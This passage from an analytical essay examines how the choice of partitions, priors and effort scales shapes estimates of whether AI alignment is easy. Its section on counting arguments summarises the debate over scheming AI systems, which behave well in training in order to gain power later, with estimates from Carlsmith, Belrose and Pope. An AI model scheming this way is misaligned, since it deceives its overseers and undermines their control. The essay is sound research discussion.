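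Weights on methods may be affected too, since they divide a fixed total, like a budget. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, members of a liberal arts college divided student aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the total for households earning $75,000 or less changed a lot with the arbitrary choice of brackets. A survey that asks how much each of nine alignment techniques counts could easily have the same problem.

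These results may not apply to specialists. None of the experiments involved alignment researchers, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a mathematical model of how people judge probabilities, predicts a weaker pull towards equal shares when people know more. But even alignment specialists have little direct evidence about the systems that worry them most. Ding and Feldman also cite a study in which experienced human resources professionals spread their choices of job applicants across whichever categories the researchers had sorted the applicants into.

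Two obvious remedies don't seem to work very well. One is to let people give a range, such as 20% to 50%, instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the lower and upper limits that untrained people gave also depended on the partition. The other is to rely on markets, where people can profit from mistaken prices. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study by Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues that included an experiment in which 192 people bet on financial, sporting and weather events. The market prices still showed partition dependence.

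Asking the same question with two different lists helps more. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of the person's real support for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. For example, a researcher might give "easy" 26% when asked "easy or not?" but give levels 1 to 3 a total of 20% on the ten-level list. Equal weights would give 50% and 30%. If the equal-weights prior has the same influence on both answers, that influence must be 30%, because the answers differ by 6 points and the equal-weights figures differ by 20. Removing it leaves an underlying probability of about 16%, lower than either answer. This correction depends heavily on the model, but a large gap between the two answers is a useful warning even without the correction.

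### The search for the right partition

Philosophers have long known that the principle of indifference gives different answers for different partitions. The problem is worse for continuous quantities, as in Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle. If one partition were correct, equal shares could still settle the number.

Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) proposes applying indifference to the facts that explain the others. A world's level on Martin's scale depends on facts about training, such as whether training tends to produce deceptive aims and whether overseers can detect those aims from behaviour. These two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers. Alignment is hard only in the one where deceptive aims arise and overseers can't detect them, so giving the four combinations equal weight now yields a 75% probability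 that alignment is easy.

Huemer's proposal rules out some arbitrary partitions, because splitting level 2 for convenience doesn't create a new basic fact. But we don't know which facts about training are basic. Suppose instead that deceptive aims can arise in two independent ways, and that a third fact settles whether overseers can detect them. Alignment is then easy if neither kind arises or if overseers can detect them. If each of the three facts is as likely to hold as not, the probability that alignment is easy is 5/8, or about 63%. We would need to know how training works to choose between the two models, and if we knew that, we would have little need for the principle of indifference.

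Roger White defends the principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). He argues that the paradoxes come from mistaken judgements about the evidence, and that these judgements conflict before anyone mentions probability. On Martin's scale, for example, suppose someone judges that the evidence favours neither "easy" (levels 1 to 3) nor "not easy" (levels 4 to 10) over the other, and also that it favours no single level over any other. The evidence would then support levels 1 to 3 exactly as well as levels 4 to 10, and exactly as well as levels 4 to 6. So it would support levels 4 to 6 exactly as well as levels 4 to 10. That can't be right, because the larger group contains the smaller one and four more levels, any of which might be the true one. At least one of the two judgements must therefore be false. Greg Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* (2010) also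 argues that the supposed counterexamples don't meet the principle's condition of having no more reason to believe one possibility than another.

This is a good defence of the principle. It shows that a person can't consistently be indifferent both between "easy" and "not easy" and among the ten levels. But it doesn't show which of the two judgements to give up, so it is not much help to someone who has to state a number.

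John Norton, in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), would give up neither. He thinks a completely ignorant person should give the same degree of support to every proposition that might be true or false, including "levels 4 to 6" and "levels 4 to 10". Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of the larger group has to be the sum of its parts, so Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. White and Norton disagree about whether a proposition must gain support when it covers more live possibilities. White's position seems more natural for people with some evidence, and most people who discuss alignment have some. But if Norton is right about complete ignorance, a person who knows nothing about alignment should decline to give a number.

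Another method is to give more weight to possibilities that can be described more briefly. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write down gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. This favors simple hypotheses, and splitting a possibility into many complicated cases doesn't automatically give it more weight. However, the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a short word for "honest", it might take 20 bits to say that training makes systems honest and 23 bits to say that it makes them deceptive. The odds are then 8 to 1 for honesty, or a probability of 89%. In another language the lengths might be reversed, which would lower the probability of honesty to 11%.

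A well-known theorem limits how much the choice between general-purpose programming languages can affect description length. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two such languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. With a lot of data, that constant hardly matters. But there are only a few broad hypotheses about whether alignment is easy, and little decisive data. Even a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand, so the choice of language can decide the answer.

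### Counting arguments about scheming

A dispute about *scheming* shows how much can depend on weights of this kind. A scheming AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting such systems. Power is useful for almost any long-term goal, so far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended. If training could end up at any of the goals that produce good behaviour, it may well end up at one that leads to scheming.

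Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of this argument, which assumes that every goal is about equally likely, from a "hazy" version, which assumes only that there are many ways to be a schemer. He relies on the hazy version, and concludes that we should take the possibility of scheming seriously unless we have a reason to think that training avoids it. Partly for this reason, he gives a probability of about 25% that training with ordinary methods would produce a schemer, if the system is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

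Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost never generalise to new examples, which they routinely do. Nearly all the mathematical functions that agree with a network's training data give nonsense on new data, because the training data place no limits on what a function does elsewhere. Belrose and Pope think the mistake lies in applying indifference to the functions, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

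This objection to the strict version is convincing. Training doesn't pick a function at random, so the number of functions of each type is a poor guide to the result. But the objection doesn't show that schemers are rare. Evan Hubinger responded that we should count parameter settings instead of functions. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more such settings. Counting settings can explain why networks generalise, but it leaves open whether more settings produce schemers or honest systems.

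Hubinger's reply seems right, but it replaces one set of weights with another. Training doesn't choose settings uniformly either, since it starts in a particular region and moves in the directions that the data and rewards favour. Both sides need the probability that the actual training process ends at a schemer, and they can only estimate it by studying that process. The hazy version is still a reason not to dismiss scheming without evidence, but it can't support a precise figure. Someone who thinks that training strongly favours simple, honest behaviour has no reason to change their mind because of the number of alternatives.

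### Drawing up a list

No rule for dividing the possibilities makes it safe to weight them equally, but we can draw up the list so that how we divide it does little harm.

With a fixed budget, two methods that have the same chance of success in every world affect the easiness score only through the sum of their weights. They can therefore be merged into one method with their combined weight. Likewise, anyone who splits a method should divide its weight among the parts. In the example with nine techniques, interpretability-based oversight has a weight of 1/9, so each of its four variants should get 1/36. A level 5 world then keeps its score of 5/9.

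Real methods rarely have exactly the same chance of success, so in practice two methods should share an entry if the failure of one for technical reasons would make you almost certain that the other fails, and its success would make you almost certain that the other succeeds. Two versions of RLHF that differ only in how people rate the answers would probably pass this test, but RLHF and interpretability-based oversight would not. Methods that tend to fail together without being the same raise a separate problem. It is usually best to set weights for broad families of methods first and then divide each family's weight among its members, because a new variant then won't change the family's total. That total should change only for a reason that bears on what the weights mean, not because an old technique has a new name.

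One name can also cover two methods. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that Constitutional AI might be enough for a plain language model but fail for an equally capable system built with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. If so, the list should have a separate entry for each kind of system. Developers also combine techniques, so each entry should be a complete package they could apply. For example, Martin's level 6 includes the oversight and training methods from the lower levels as well as interpretability tools, so "interpretability tools" alone would be an incomplete entry.

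The hardest entry to weight is the one for methods nobody has thought of yet. Ten years ago, a list of alignment methods would have contained neither Constitutional AI nor RLHF in its present form. Leaving out this entry gives all unknown methods a weight of zero. A single line for "other methods" is better, but people tend to underestimate what such a line contains. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, people estimated the probabilities of different diagnoses for a patient. Some saw two named diagnoses and a category for everything else, while others saw the contents of that category listed separately. The estimates added up to more than 100% for both groups, but the excess was larger with the longer list. Nobody can list unknown alignment methods separately, so the weight of "other" needs a deliberate decision.

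Suppose the known methods have an average chance of success of 0.7 in some world, and unknown methods get 20% of the weight. If r is the average chance that the unknown methods succeed in that world, the easiness score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × r, which lies between 0.56 and 0.76. With τ at 0.6, the world is easy if r is at least 0.2 and not easy otherwise. Nobody can measure r, but we can calculate the easy-world probability with a low and a high value of r and report both. If the two are far apart, the answer depends mostly on methods that don't exist yet, and listing more existing methods won't make it more certain.

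## Choosing a scale for effort

Even with a list of methods, we still have to decide how to measure the effort spent on them. The unit usually matters less than which steps on the scale count as equal. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 could count as equal to going from 100 to 110, because both add 10, or to going from 100 to 200, because both double the total. The principle of indifference is even harder to apply to effort than to a list of methods, because effort varies continuously and has no separate entries to count.

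### Random chords and a cube factory

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this problem in 1889. Draw a circle and, inside it, an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three answers:

1. Pick the two ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one of the ends. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the first end, so the probability is 1/3.
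2. Pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, anywhere from zero to one radius. Each side of the triangle lies exactly half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. The probability is therefore 1/2.
3. Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

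All three answers come from applying the principle of indifference, each to a different quantity: a position on the circumference, a distance and an area. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, adds that there are infinitely many ways to measure a set of chords, and that for any answer between 0 and 1, there is probably one that produces it.

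The philosopher Bas van Fraassen invented a simpler case, which Wolfgang Schwarz retells in *Simplicity and indifference*. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, so their volumes are up to 8 cm³. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm seems to be 1/2, since that is half the range of lengths. But such a cube has a volume of at most 1 cm³, which is an eighth of the range of volumes, so the probability also seems to be 1/8.

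### The same problem with effort

As an invented example, suppose there is only one alignment method, which is certain to work if developers spend at least D units of effort on it and certain to fail otherwise. We know only that D is between 1 and 1,000, and the budget is 10 units.

| What gets equal credence | Calculation | Probability that 10 units are enough | Median of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of effort (uniform in D) | 9/999 | 0.9% | about 500 |
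| Equal multiples of effort (log-uniform) | log 10 / log 1,000 | 33% | about 32 |
| Equal steps in the rate of progress (uniform in 1/D) | 0.9/0.999 | 90% | about 2 |

The log-uniform distribution gives every doubling of effort the same probability within the bounds. If the whole job takes D units of effort, the rate 1/D is the share that one unit completes. A funder might think about the total cost, D, and a research manager about the rate of progress, 1/D. If both claimed to know nothing except the bounds, and each spread probability evenly over their own quantity, the funder would be almost certain that the budget is too small and the manager would be fairly confident that it is enough.

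Under the best-method definition, the budget is fixed and the scale affects only our credences about D. Under the typical-method definition, the scale also affects the weighting over levels of effort. With a single method, a world's easiness score is the share of that weighting on efforts of at least D. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.6 and the weighting runs from 1 to 1,000 units. If equal amounts of effort get equal weight, a world counts as easy when D is at most about 400. The limit falls to about 16 if equal multiples get equal weight, and to about 1.7 if equal steps in the rate do. If our credence in D is log-uniform over the same range, the probability of an easy world is 87%, 40% or 7%, respectively.

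Using the same scale for both the credences and the weighting, which may seem more consistent, makes the easy-world probability 40% whichever scale is chosen. A world passes the threshold if D is among the lowest 40% of the efforts in the weighting. If D has the same distribution as those efforts, the probability of this is always 40%, which is simply 1 − τ and provides no information about alignment.

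### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to reason about problems whose difficulty we don't know even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, creating a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. Each needs to be solved only once, and there may be no similar solved problems to compare it with. By contrast, anyone who has timed themselves proofreading a few pages can estimate how long a whole book will take.

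In his model, a problem has a threshold D. People solve it completely when they have spent D resources and make no useful progress before that. If we have no idea of the scale of D, our credences should not favour any scale over another. Suppose researchers have failed after 10 units of effort in one case and after 1,000 in another. The chance that doubling the total will be enough should then be the same in both cases. Only a power law has this property:

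P(D > kz, given D > z) = k^(−α)

Here z is the effort spent so far without success, k is the multiple by which people increase it, and α is a positive number. This is called a Pareto distribution. Doubling the effort succeeds with probability 50% if α is 1, but only 7% if α is 0.1. Cotton-Barratt doesn't see how to work out α by pure reasoning, but he hopes to estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved.

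One reader asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether it had done so for any set of solved problems. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't really defending the distribution, and that Fallenstein and Mennen, who had proposed it for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI, gave more thorough reasons. He also has reservations about the distribution, because it implies that the problem is certainly solvable and that every minute of work has a real chance of solving it, even when we can see that the solution is not close.

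He therefore turns to a weaker assumption. Someone is very uncertain about difficulty if, for example, they give no tenfold range of D a probability above 30%. When we plot such a person's credences on a logarithmic scale, the curve is probably smooth and wide, with a single peak. A flat line between a lower bound x and an upper bound y is a crude approximation to this curve, and it corresponds to the log-uniform distribution. The chance of success with a total effort of z is then

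P(success by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

With bounds of 1 and 1,000 and a budget of 10, this gives the 33% in the table. That range is slightly too narrow for the 30% test, because it contains only three tenfold steps and each gets 33%. It would pass if the upper bound were at least 2,150 times the lower one, but Cotton-Barratt says the 30% can be adjusted.

If researchers have spent 10 units of effort without success, and would have recognised success, then D is above 10. We then remove the part of the distribution below 10 and scale up the rest. The probability that doubling the effort to 20 units succeeds is now log 2 / log 100, or 15%. Before the work began, the probability that D was between 10 and 20 was only 10%. It rose because the failure ruled out values of D below 10. But the failure lowered the overall probability of a solution within 20 units from 43% to 15%.

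These answers depend heavily on the bounds. Raising the upper bound from 1,000 to a million cuts the original 33% to 17%, and the chance of success from doubling after 10 failed units from 15% to 6%. Lowering the lower bound from 1 to 0.1 raises the 33% to 50%. The model also gives implausible results near the upper bound. After 500 units without success, it implies that doubling the effort is certain to work, since D cannot exceed 1,000, even if someone chose that bound only because it was a round number.

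Another problem is that alignment may be impossible with the methods on the list. Cotton-Barratt told a reader who raised this kind of case that the model gives the chances if the problem is solvable, and that we can multiply them by the probability that it is. If that probability is 80%, the 33% becomes 27%. Failure is then also evidence that the problem is unsolvable. After 10 units of effort without success, the probability that it is solvable drops from 80% to about 73%, and the chance that doubling the effort works is about 11% instead of 15%.

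Cotton-Barratt describes two other cases where a flat line fits poorly. In one, a problem includes a large, predictable piece of work as well as the uncertain part, so D can't be smaller than the predictable piece. In the other, people know a slow but reliable way to solve the problem and are only unsure whether a faster one exists, so much of the probability is at the amount of effort the slow way takes. Both could happen in alignment. For example, every method might need the same long programme of safety tests.

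Another reader doubted that technical progress is simply success or failure, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that this binary model is not always a good one. It fits alignment best when the success condition is strict and developers get credit only for meeting it. If partial progress would also reduce the risk, a success function that rises gradually with effort is better.

In an overview of the series, Cotton-Barratt calls the models "quite crude but easy to work with". He also gives a separate reason to think in multiples of effort. As a first approximation, the benefits of work on a whole research field often seem to grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it, and some simple models of research predict this too. This is probably a better reason than ignorance, because people can check it.

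### Jaynes's argument from symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) argues that Bertrand's question has one correct answer. If he is right, a similar argument might determine which scale to use for effort.

Jaynes imagines someone tossing long straws at random onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't mention the direction from which we look at the circle, its exact size or its exact position. If it has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on any of these, and two people who differ only in such respects should assign the same probabilities. Each of the three symmetries restricts where the midpoints of the chords can fall:

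- *Rotation.* The probability can depend only on a midpoint's distance from the centre.
- *Size.* A smaller circle with the same centre has to give the same answer. It follows that a midpoint lies within a fraction f of the radius with probability f^q, for some positive number q. Picking the two ends at random doesn't fit this formula, which rules out the answer 1/3. A chord is longer than the triangle's side if f is below one half, so the answer must be (1/2)^q. This is 1/2 if q is 1, and 1/4 if q is 2.
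- *Position.* A circle slightly to one side also has to give the same answer. Only q = 1 allows this, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and his colleague Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches wide. The lengths of the chords from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction. Jaynes explains that nobody has enough skill to toss straws to form one pattern on this circle and a different one on a circle next to it. He concludes that we should apply indifference to equivalent problems rather than to events, where our intuitions are unreliable.

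Louis Marinoff disagreed in 1994 because he thought Bertrand had combined several questions, each of which has a consistent answer once we know how the chord is produced. Shackel replies with van Fraassen's objection that the principle of indifference was supposed to give us probabilities when nobody has told us which quantity to treat as uniform, so it fails if we need that information first.

But Shackel doesn't accept Jaynes's solution either. A long straw that crosses one circle also crosses others, so it links their chords. The argument from position depends on this link, but Bertrand asked only about a chord of a circle. Shackel concludes that Jaynes solved a narrower problem. Alon Drory goes further in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015). He argues that the symmetries of rotation, size and position can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, depending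 on the physical procedure we apply them to. If someone throws a dart at the circle and uses the point it hits as the chord's midpoint, for example, the answer is 1/4.

Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi are more hopeful. In *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), they claim that the question has a unique answer if we state it unambiguously and apply indifference at the level where the random choice happens. This is sensible advice for straws and darts, but it is hard to follow for alignment because the effort alignment requires is a fixed but unknown fact that no random procedure selected.

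Averaging over all the scales doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which scales we include. With equal weights, the three probabilities in the effort example average 41%. If we add a fourth scale, uniform in D², which gives a probability of about 0.01%, the average falls to 31%. Shackel makes the same objection to averaging over ways to pick a chord. We would need to know how much weight each way deserves, and choosing those weights raises the original problem again.

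### Which symmetries apply to effort

Jaynes's approach is still useful for effort, because it shows what we assume when we choose each scale. The table lists three changes in how we describe the same problem. A distribution "keeps its form" if it is still the same type, such as log-uniform, after the change, with its bounds converted to match.

| Change | Uniform in D | Log-uniform | Uniform in 1/D |
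|---|---|---|---|
| New unit, such as months instead of years | Keeps its form | Keeps its form | Keeps its form |
| Raising D to a power | Changes | Keeps its form | Changes |
| Adding a fixed cost to D | Keeps its form | Changes | Changes |

All three distributions keep the same form when the unit changes, so we can't use this symmetry alone to choose between them. They are all power laws, with a probability density that is constant for the first, proportional to 1/D for the second and to 1/D² for the third. This is why Cotton-Barratt's assumption about scale led to a power law but didn't determine α, just as Jaynes's assumption about the size of the circle didn't determine q.

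The log-uniform distribution is the only power law that keeps its form when we raise D to a power. A cube's volume is the third power of its side, and the rate 1/D is D to the power −1. A log-uniform distribution therefore gives the same answer whether we use sides or volumes, and whether we use total effort or the rate of progress. In a research organisation, coordination might take up so much time that useful output grows only with the square root of the number of staff. Someone who measured effort by staff would still agree with someone who measured it by useful output if both used log-uniform distributions with matching bounds.

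But a log-uniform distribution causes trouble when part of the effort is fixed. Suppose that every method needs 50 units of safety testing in addition to D, and that 60 units are available in total. This leaves 10 units for the uncertain part, so with D log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 the chance of success is 33%. Someone with the same information who instead applies the log-uniform distribution to the total, which lies between 51 and 1,050, gets only 5%, because they have treated a known amount of effort as uncertain.

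The uniform distribution passes the test of adding a fixed amount of effort, but it fails the test with powers. Since no distribution passes all the tests, we have to decide which symmetries our problem has. Jaynes admits he can't solve every problem of this kind. His example is a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if we treat the proportion of wine as uniform, but 1/3 if we treat the ratio of water to wine as uniform. He suggests that such problems may have so many symmetries that no answer can satisfy them all.

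Assigning equal probability to equal multiples of research effort seems more justified than assigning it to equal amounts. Someone who doesn't know whether alignment needs a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand would hardly say that it almost certainly needs more than ten thousand, but a uniform distribution over this range gives that a probability of 90%, compared with 33% for a log-uniform distribution. The log-uniform distribution is a reasonable default once we have subtracted any fixed effort, but the symmetry supports only its shape, so we need other grounds for choosing where the range starts and ends.

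The bounds are necessary because giving equal probability to infinitely many doublings would make the total exceed 1. The cube factory example has no lower bound on the side, so we have to invent one. If the smallest cube has a side of 0.02 cm, the log-uniform probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 85%, whether we calculate it from sides or volumes. If the smallest side is 0.002 cm, the probability is 90%. The log-uniform distribution therefore replaces van Fraassen's two answers with one, but that answer depends on the lower bound we choose.

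Historical comparisons can suggest only rough bounds for alignment. Someone who thinks that alignment lies between the steam engine and Apollo on Olah's scale could use the earlier estimates of 15,000 and 3.5 million person-years as bounds. A budget of 100,000 person-years would then have a 35% chance of being enough. If the upper bound were ten times higher, the chance would be 24%.

### Effort and calendar time

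People often ask whether researchers will solve alignment by a certain year, not with a certain amount of effort. The two questions are closely related when the total effort spent so far grows by the same percentage every year, as it does when the workforce has been growing exponentially for a long time. The logarithm of total effort then rises by the same amount each year, so a log-uniform distribution over total effort is a uniform distribution over calendar time.

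Suppose researchers in a field have spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, the total grows by 25% a year, and D is log-uniform between 1,000 and a million. The total reaches a million after about 31 years, and the solution is equally likely to come in any of those years, with a probability of about 3.2% for each. Spreading credence evenly over the next 31 years therefore gives almost the same forecasts as spreading it evenly over the logarithm of effort.

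This agreement ends if the workforce stops growing. Suppose it stays at 250 researchers from now on. The first year still adds 25% to the total, so its chance of success is again 3.2%. But the tenth year raises the total only from 3,250 to 3,500 researcher-years, so its chance of success is about 1.1%. Reaching 10,000 researcher-years takes 36 years instead of about 10. Anyone who gives a forecast in calendar time should therefore say how fast they expect the workforce to grow.

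Calendar time can also matter. If each experiment has to run for six months before the next one can start, ten experiments take five years, however many people the field employs. In that case, researcher-years alone are a misleading measure of effort.

### Davidson's three kinds of trial

Tom Davidson faced a similar choice in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to estimate the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2036, using little more than the fact that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. His question was about capability rather than alignment, but both require estimating the probability of reaching a research goal that nobody has reached.

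Davidson divides the history of the field into trials, and each failure lowers the estimated chance that a trial succeeds. In the simplest version, if the first trial has a 1 in N chance of success, then after n failures the next has a 1 in (N + n) chance. He sets the starting chance by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals and with major technological developments.

The result depends on what counts as one trial. If a trial is a calendar year, Davidson's central estimate for the starting chance of success is about 1 in 300. After 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success within the next 16 years is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI, which gives about 8%. Defining it as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop AI systems gives about 15%. The last two results are higher mainly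 because research effort and computing power were growing quickly.

Davidson's overall central estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. AI has changed so much since then that these figures are out of date as forecasts, but the approach is still a good model. He calculated the answer for each definition, without claiming that any one was uniquely correct, so that readers could see how much the choice mattered. He then combined the answers with weights based on his own judgement.

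The central estimates differ by a factor of about four, compared with about a hundred in the effort example. The difference is probably smaller because Davidson used comparisons with other research to limit the starting chance, so the choice of scale mattered less. Someone estimating the effort that alignment needs should also look for such comparisons, even poor ones, before relying on the shape of a distribution.

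### Choosing and stating a unit

A good unit of effort measures something that limits progress and that decision-makers can control. Researcher-years suit a method whose main obstacle is a shortage of ideas, and computing power suits one that depends on large training runs. Money is convenient for funders, but the amount of research it buys changes with salaries and the price of computing. Researcher-years have a similar problem if AI systems do part of the work, because each human researcher-year then produces more. Anyone who defines the probability using researcher-years therefore needs to specify whether AI labour counts.

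People also need to say whether they mean total or additional effort, and from what date they are counting, because these choices can lead to very different probabilities. Suppose researchers have already spent 1,000 units of effort without success. If total effort is log-uniform between 1,000 and 100,000 units, there is a 2% chance that another 100 units will be enough. If instead the additional effort is log-uniform between 1 and 99,000 units, the chance is 40%. Total effort is the additional effort plus the 1,000 units already spent, so the two quantities can't both be log-uniform.

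Whether to measure total or additional effort depends on how much past work is likely to help. If researchers have been building steadily towards a solution, total effort is more natural to use, because another 100 units add only 10% to the work already done. If they are about to start on a completely new method, past work may be largely irrelevant and additional effort makes more sense, though its lower bound needs a better justification than "at least one unit".

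A complete statement about effort could look like this: "I give 80% credence that this method can meet the success condition at all. If it can, I think it needs between 100 and 100,000 additional researcher-years from January 2027, counting human labour only, with equal credence for every doubling. Safety testing takes another 500 researcher-years." With a total budget of 3,500 researcher-years, 3,000 remain for the uncertain part, and the probability of success is 0.8 × log 30 / log 1,000, or 39%.

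Repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices shows how much the result depends on them. With an upper bound of a million researcher-years, the probability falls to 30%. If the person keeps the original bounds but gives equal credence to equal amounts of effort, it falls to 2%. They may have good reasons to reject the 2% figure, such as evidence that success in similar research depends on multiples of effort. If they have none, the original 39% comes mostly from the choice of scale, and they should say so when they give it.

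## Combining methods and effort when they depend on each other

The weighting μ gives a share to every pair of method and effort. Multiplying a list of method weights by a single distribution for effort gives the right μ only if every method gets the same mix of budgets, which is rarely true.

In an invented example, a feedback method works almost as well on a small budget as on a large one, while a new training paradigm works only on a large one. In some world, the feedback method has a 0.8 chance of success on the small budget and 0.9 on the large one, while the new paradigm has no chance on the small budget and a 0.8 chance on the large one. Each method has half the weight, and so does each budget.

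| Which method gets the large budget | Pairs and their shares | Easiness score |
|---|---|---|
| Either, independently | All four pairs, 1/4 each | 0.625 |
| The new paradigm | Feedback with small, paradigm with large, 1/2 each | 0.8 |
| The feedback method | Feedback with large, paradigm with small, 1/2 each | 0.45 |

With the threshold τ at 0.6, the world is easy in the first two rows but not in the third, although the separate weights for methods and budgets are the same in every row. We therefore need the joint distribution, and the simplest way to state it is to give each method a weight and its own distribution of effort. We can still use the log-uniform default for each method, with different bounds.

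Real alignment techniques differ a lot in their "safety tax", which is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques, partly by this tax. The tax is low for RLHF but high for iterated amplification, in which a person splits every task into parts that weaker AI systems can do. It is also high for Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Someone who expects developers to give up little for safety can't consistently give the last two much weight.

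### Success with several approaches

Developers usually try several methods, and one success may be enough. Nicholas Wu models this in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). A person trying to solve a problem can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach. They have one unit of effort per unit of time to divide among their approaches. Each approach is valid with probability ν, independently of the others. Only valid approaches can produce a solution, and each does so at rate λ, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. The person can't observe which approaches are valid or how difficult the problem is.

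In this model, "easy" describes only how fast valid approaches work. An easy *world*, by contrast, is one whose easiness score reaches τ.

After Kᵢ units of effort, approach i has failed so far either because it is flawed, which has probability 1 − ν, or because it is valid but has not worked yet, which has probability ν·exp(−λKᵢ). Multiplying over the n approaches gives the chance that all of them have failed, so

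P(success) = 1 − ∏ (1 − ν + ν·exp(−λKᵢ))

Suppose ν is 0.2, λ is 1 for an easy problem and 0.1 for a hard one, and people split 10 units of effort equally among their approaches. For simplicity, assume that thinking of approaches takes no effort. The last column gives the credence, starting from even odds, that the problem is hard after all 10 units have failed to solve it.

| Approaches | Success if easy | Success if hard | Credence in "hard" after failure |
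|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% | 52% |
| 2 | 36% | 15% | 57% |
| 5 | 61% | 17% | 68% |
| 10 | 74% | 17.5% | 76% |

An easy problem that people try to solve with one method is solved about as often as a hard one that they try to solve with ten. The total effort is 10 units in both cases, so we could not tell them apart using a distribution over total effort alone.

Spreading the effort helps much more when the problem is easy. A valid approach to an easy problem has a 95% chance of working within 3 units, so most of the other 7 are wasted, and a flawed approach fails however much effort it gets. In the hard problem, valid approaches are so slow that the total effort is the main constraint. Even with an unlimited number of approaches, the chance of success would rise only to 86% for the easy problem and 18% for the hard one. In Wu's full model, the cost of each new approach limits how far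 people should spread their effort.

The example also shows why a set of approaches that people try together should count as one method. A single approach with 1 unit of effort solves the easy problem 13% of the time. If we gave each of ten such pairs of approach and effort a weight of one tenth, the average would be 13%, not the 74% for trying all ten. The average is right only if developers get a single irreversible attempt. If they can recognise a success before a failure does harm, the 74% is right, and the weight should go on a single entry, "all ten approaches with 10 units".

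How people spread their effort also affects the easy-world probability. A world specifies both how difficult the problem is and which approaches are valid. With all 10 units on one approach and τ at 0.6, every world where that approach is valid counts as easy, because the approach has a 63% chance of success even if the problem is hard. The easy-world probability is therefore 20%. Suppose the effort is spread over ten approaches instead, with the same credences about the problem and the approaches. If the problem is easy, one valid approach is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 89%. If the problem is hard, all ten would have to be valid, which almost never happens. Since the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, the easy-world probability is about 45%.

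### What failure shows about difficulty

When an approach fails, the approach may be bad or the problem may be hard. In the table, if a single approach fails after 10 units of effort, the credence in "hard" rises only from 50% to 52%, because the approach was probably flawed anyway. If the same effort is spread over ten approaches and all of them fail, the credence rises to 76%, because at least one of them would probably have solved an easy problem.

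More failed effort on the same approaches isn't always stronger evidence of difficulty. With one approach, the credence in "hard" peaks at 54% after about 3 units and then falls, reaching 50.3% after 30 units. If a valid approach would have worked by then even on a hard problem, continued failure probably means the approach is flawed, and work on a flawed approach provides no evidence about difficulty. With ten approaches, the credence peaks at 83% after about 27 units in total and falls to 53% after 300.

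Wu proves that this return to the starting credence is general. So as long as valid approaches to a hard problem work at some positive rate, the person never permanently stops thinking of new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. If hard problems are impossible, the person eventually stops. Someone who thinks alignment may have no solution should therefore treat "hard" and "impossible" as separate possibilities, because a long run of failures has different implications for each.

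Bergal (2019) reports that Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, thought the small number of AI safety problems solved so far was only weak evidence of how hard those problems are. Wu's model suggests one way he could have been right. If people have tried few approaches, or put little effort into them, both easy and hard problems will usually remain unsolved. For example, 1 unit of unsuccessful effort on one approach raises the credence in "hard" only from 50% to 53%. But the argument becomes weaker as researchers try more approaches, provided the approaches are really different.

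### Why a good search returns to abandoned approaches

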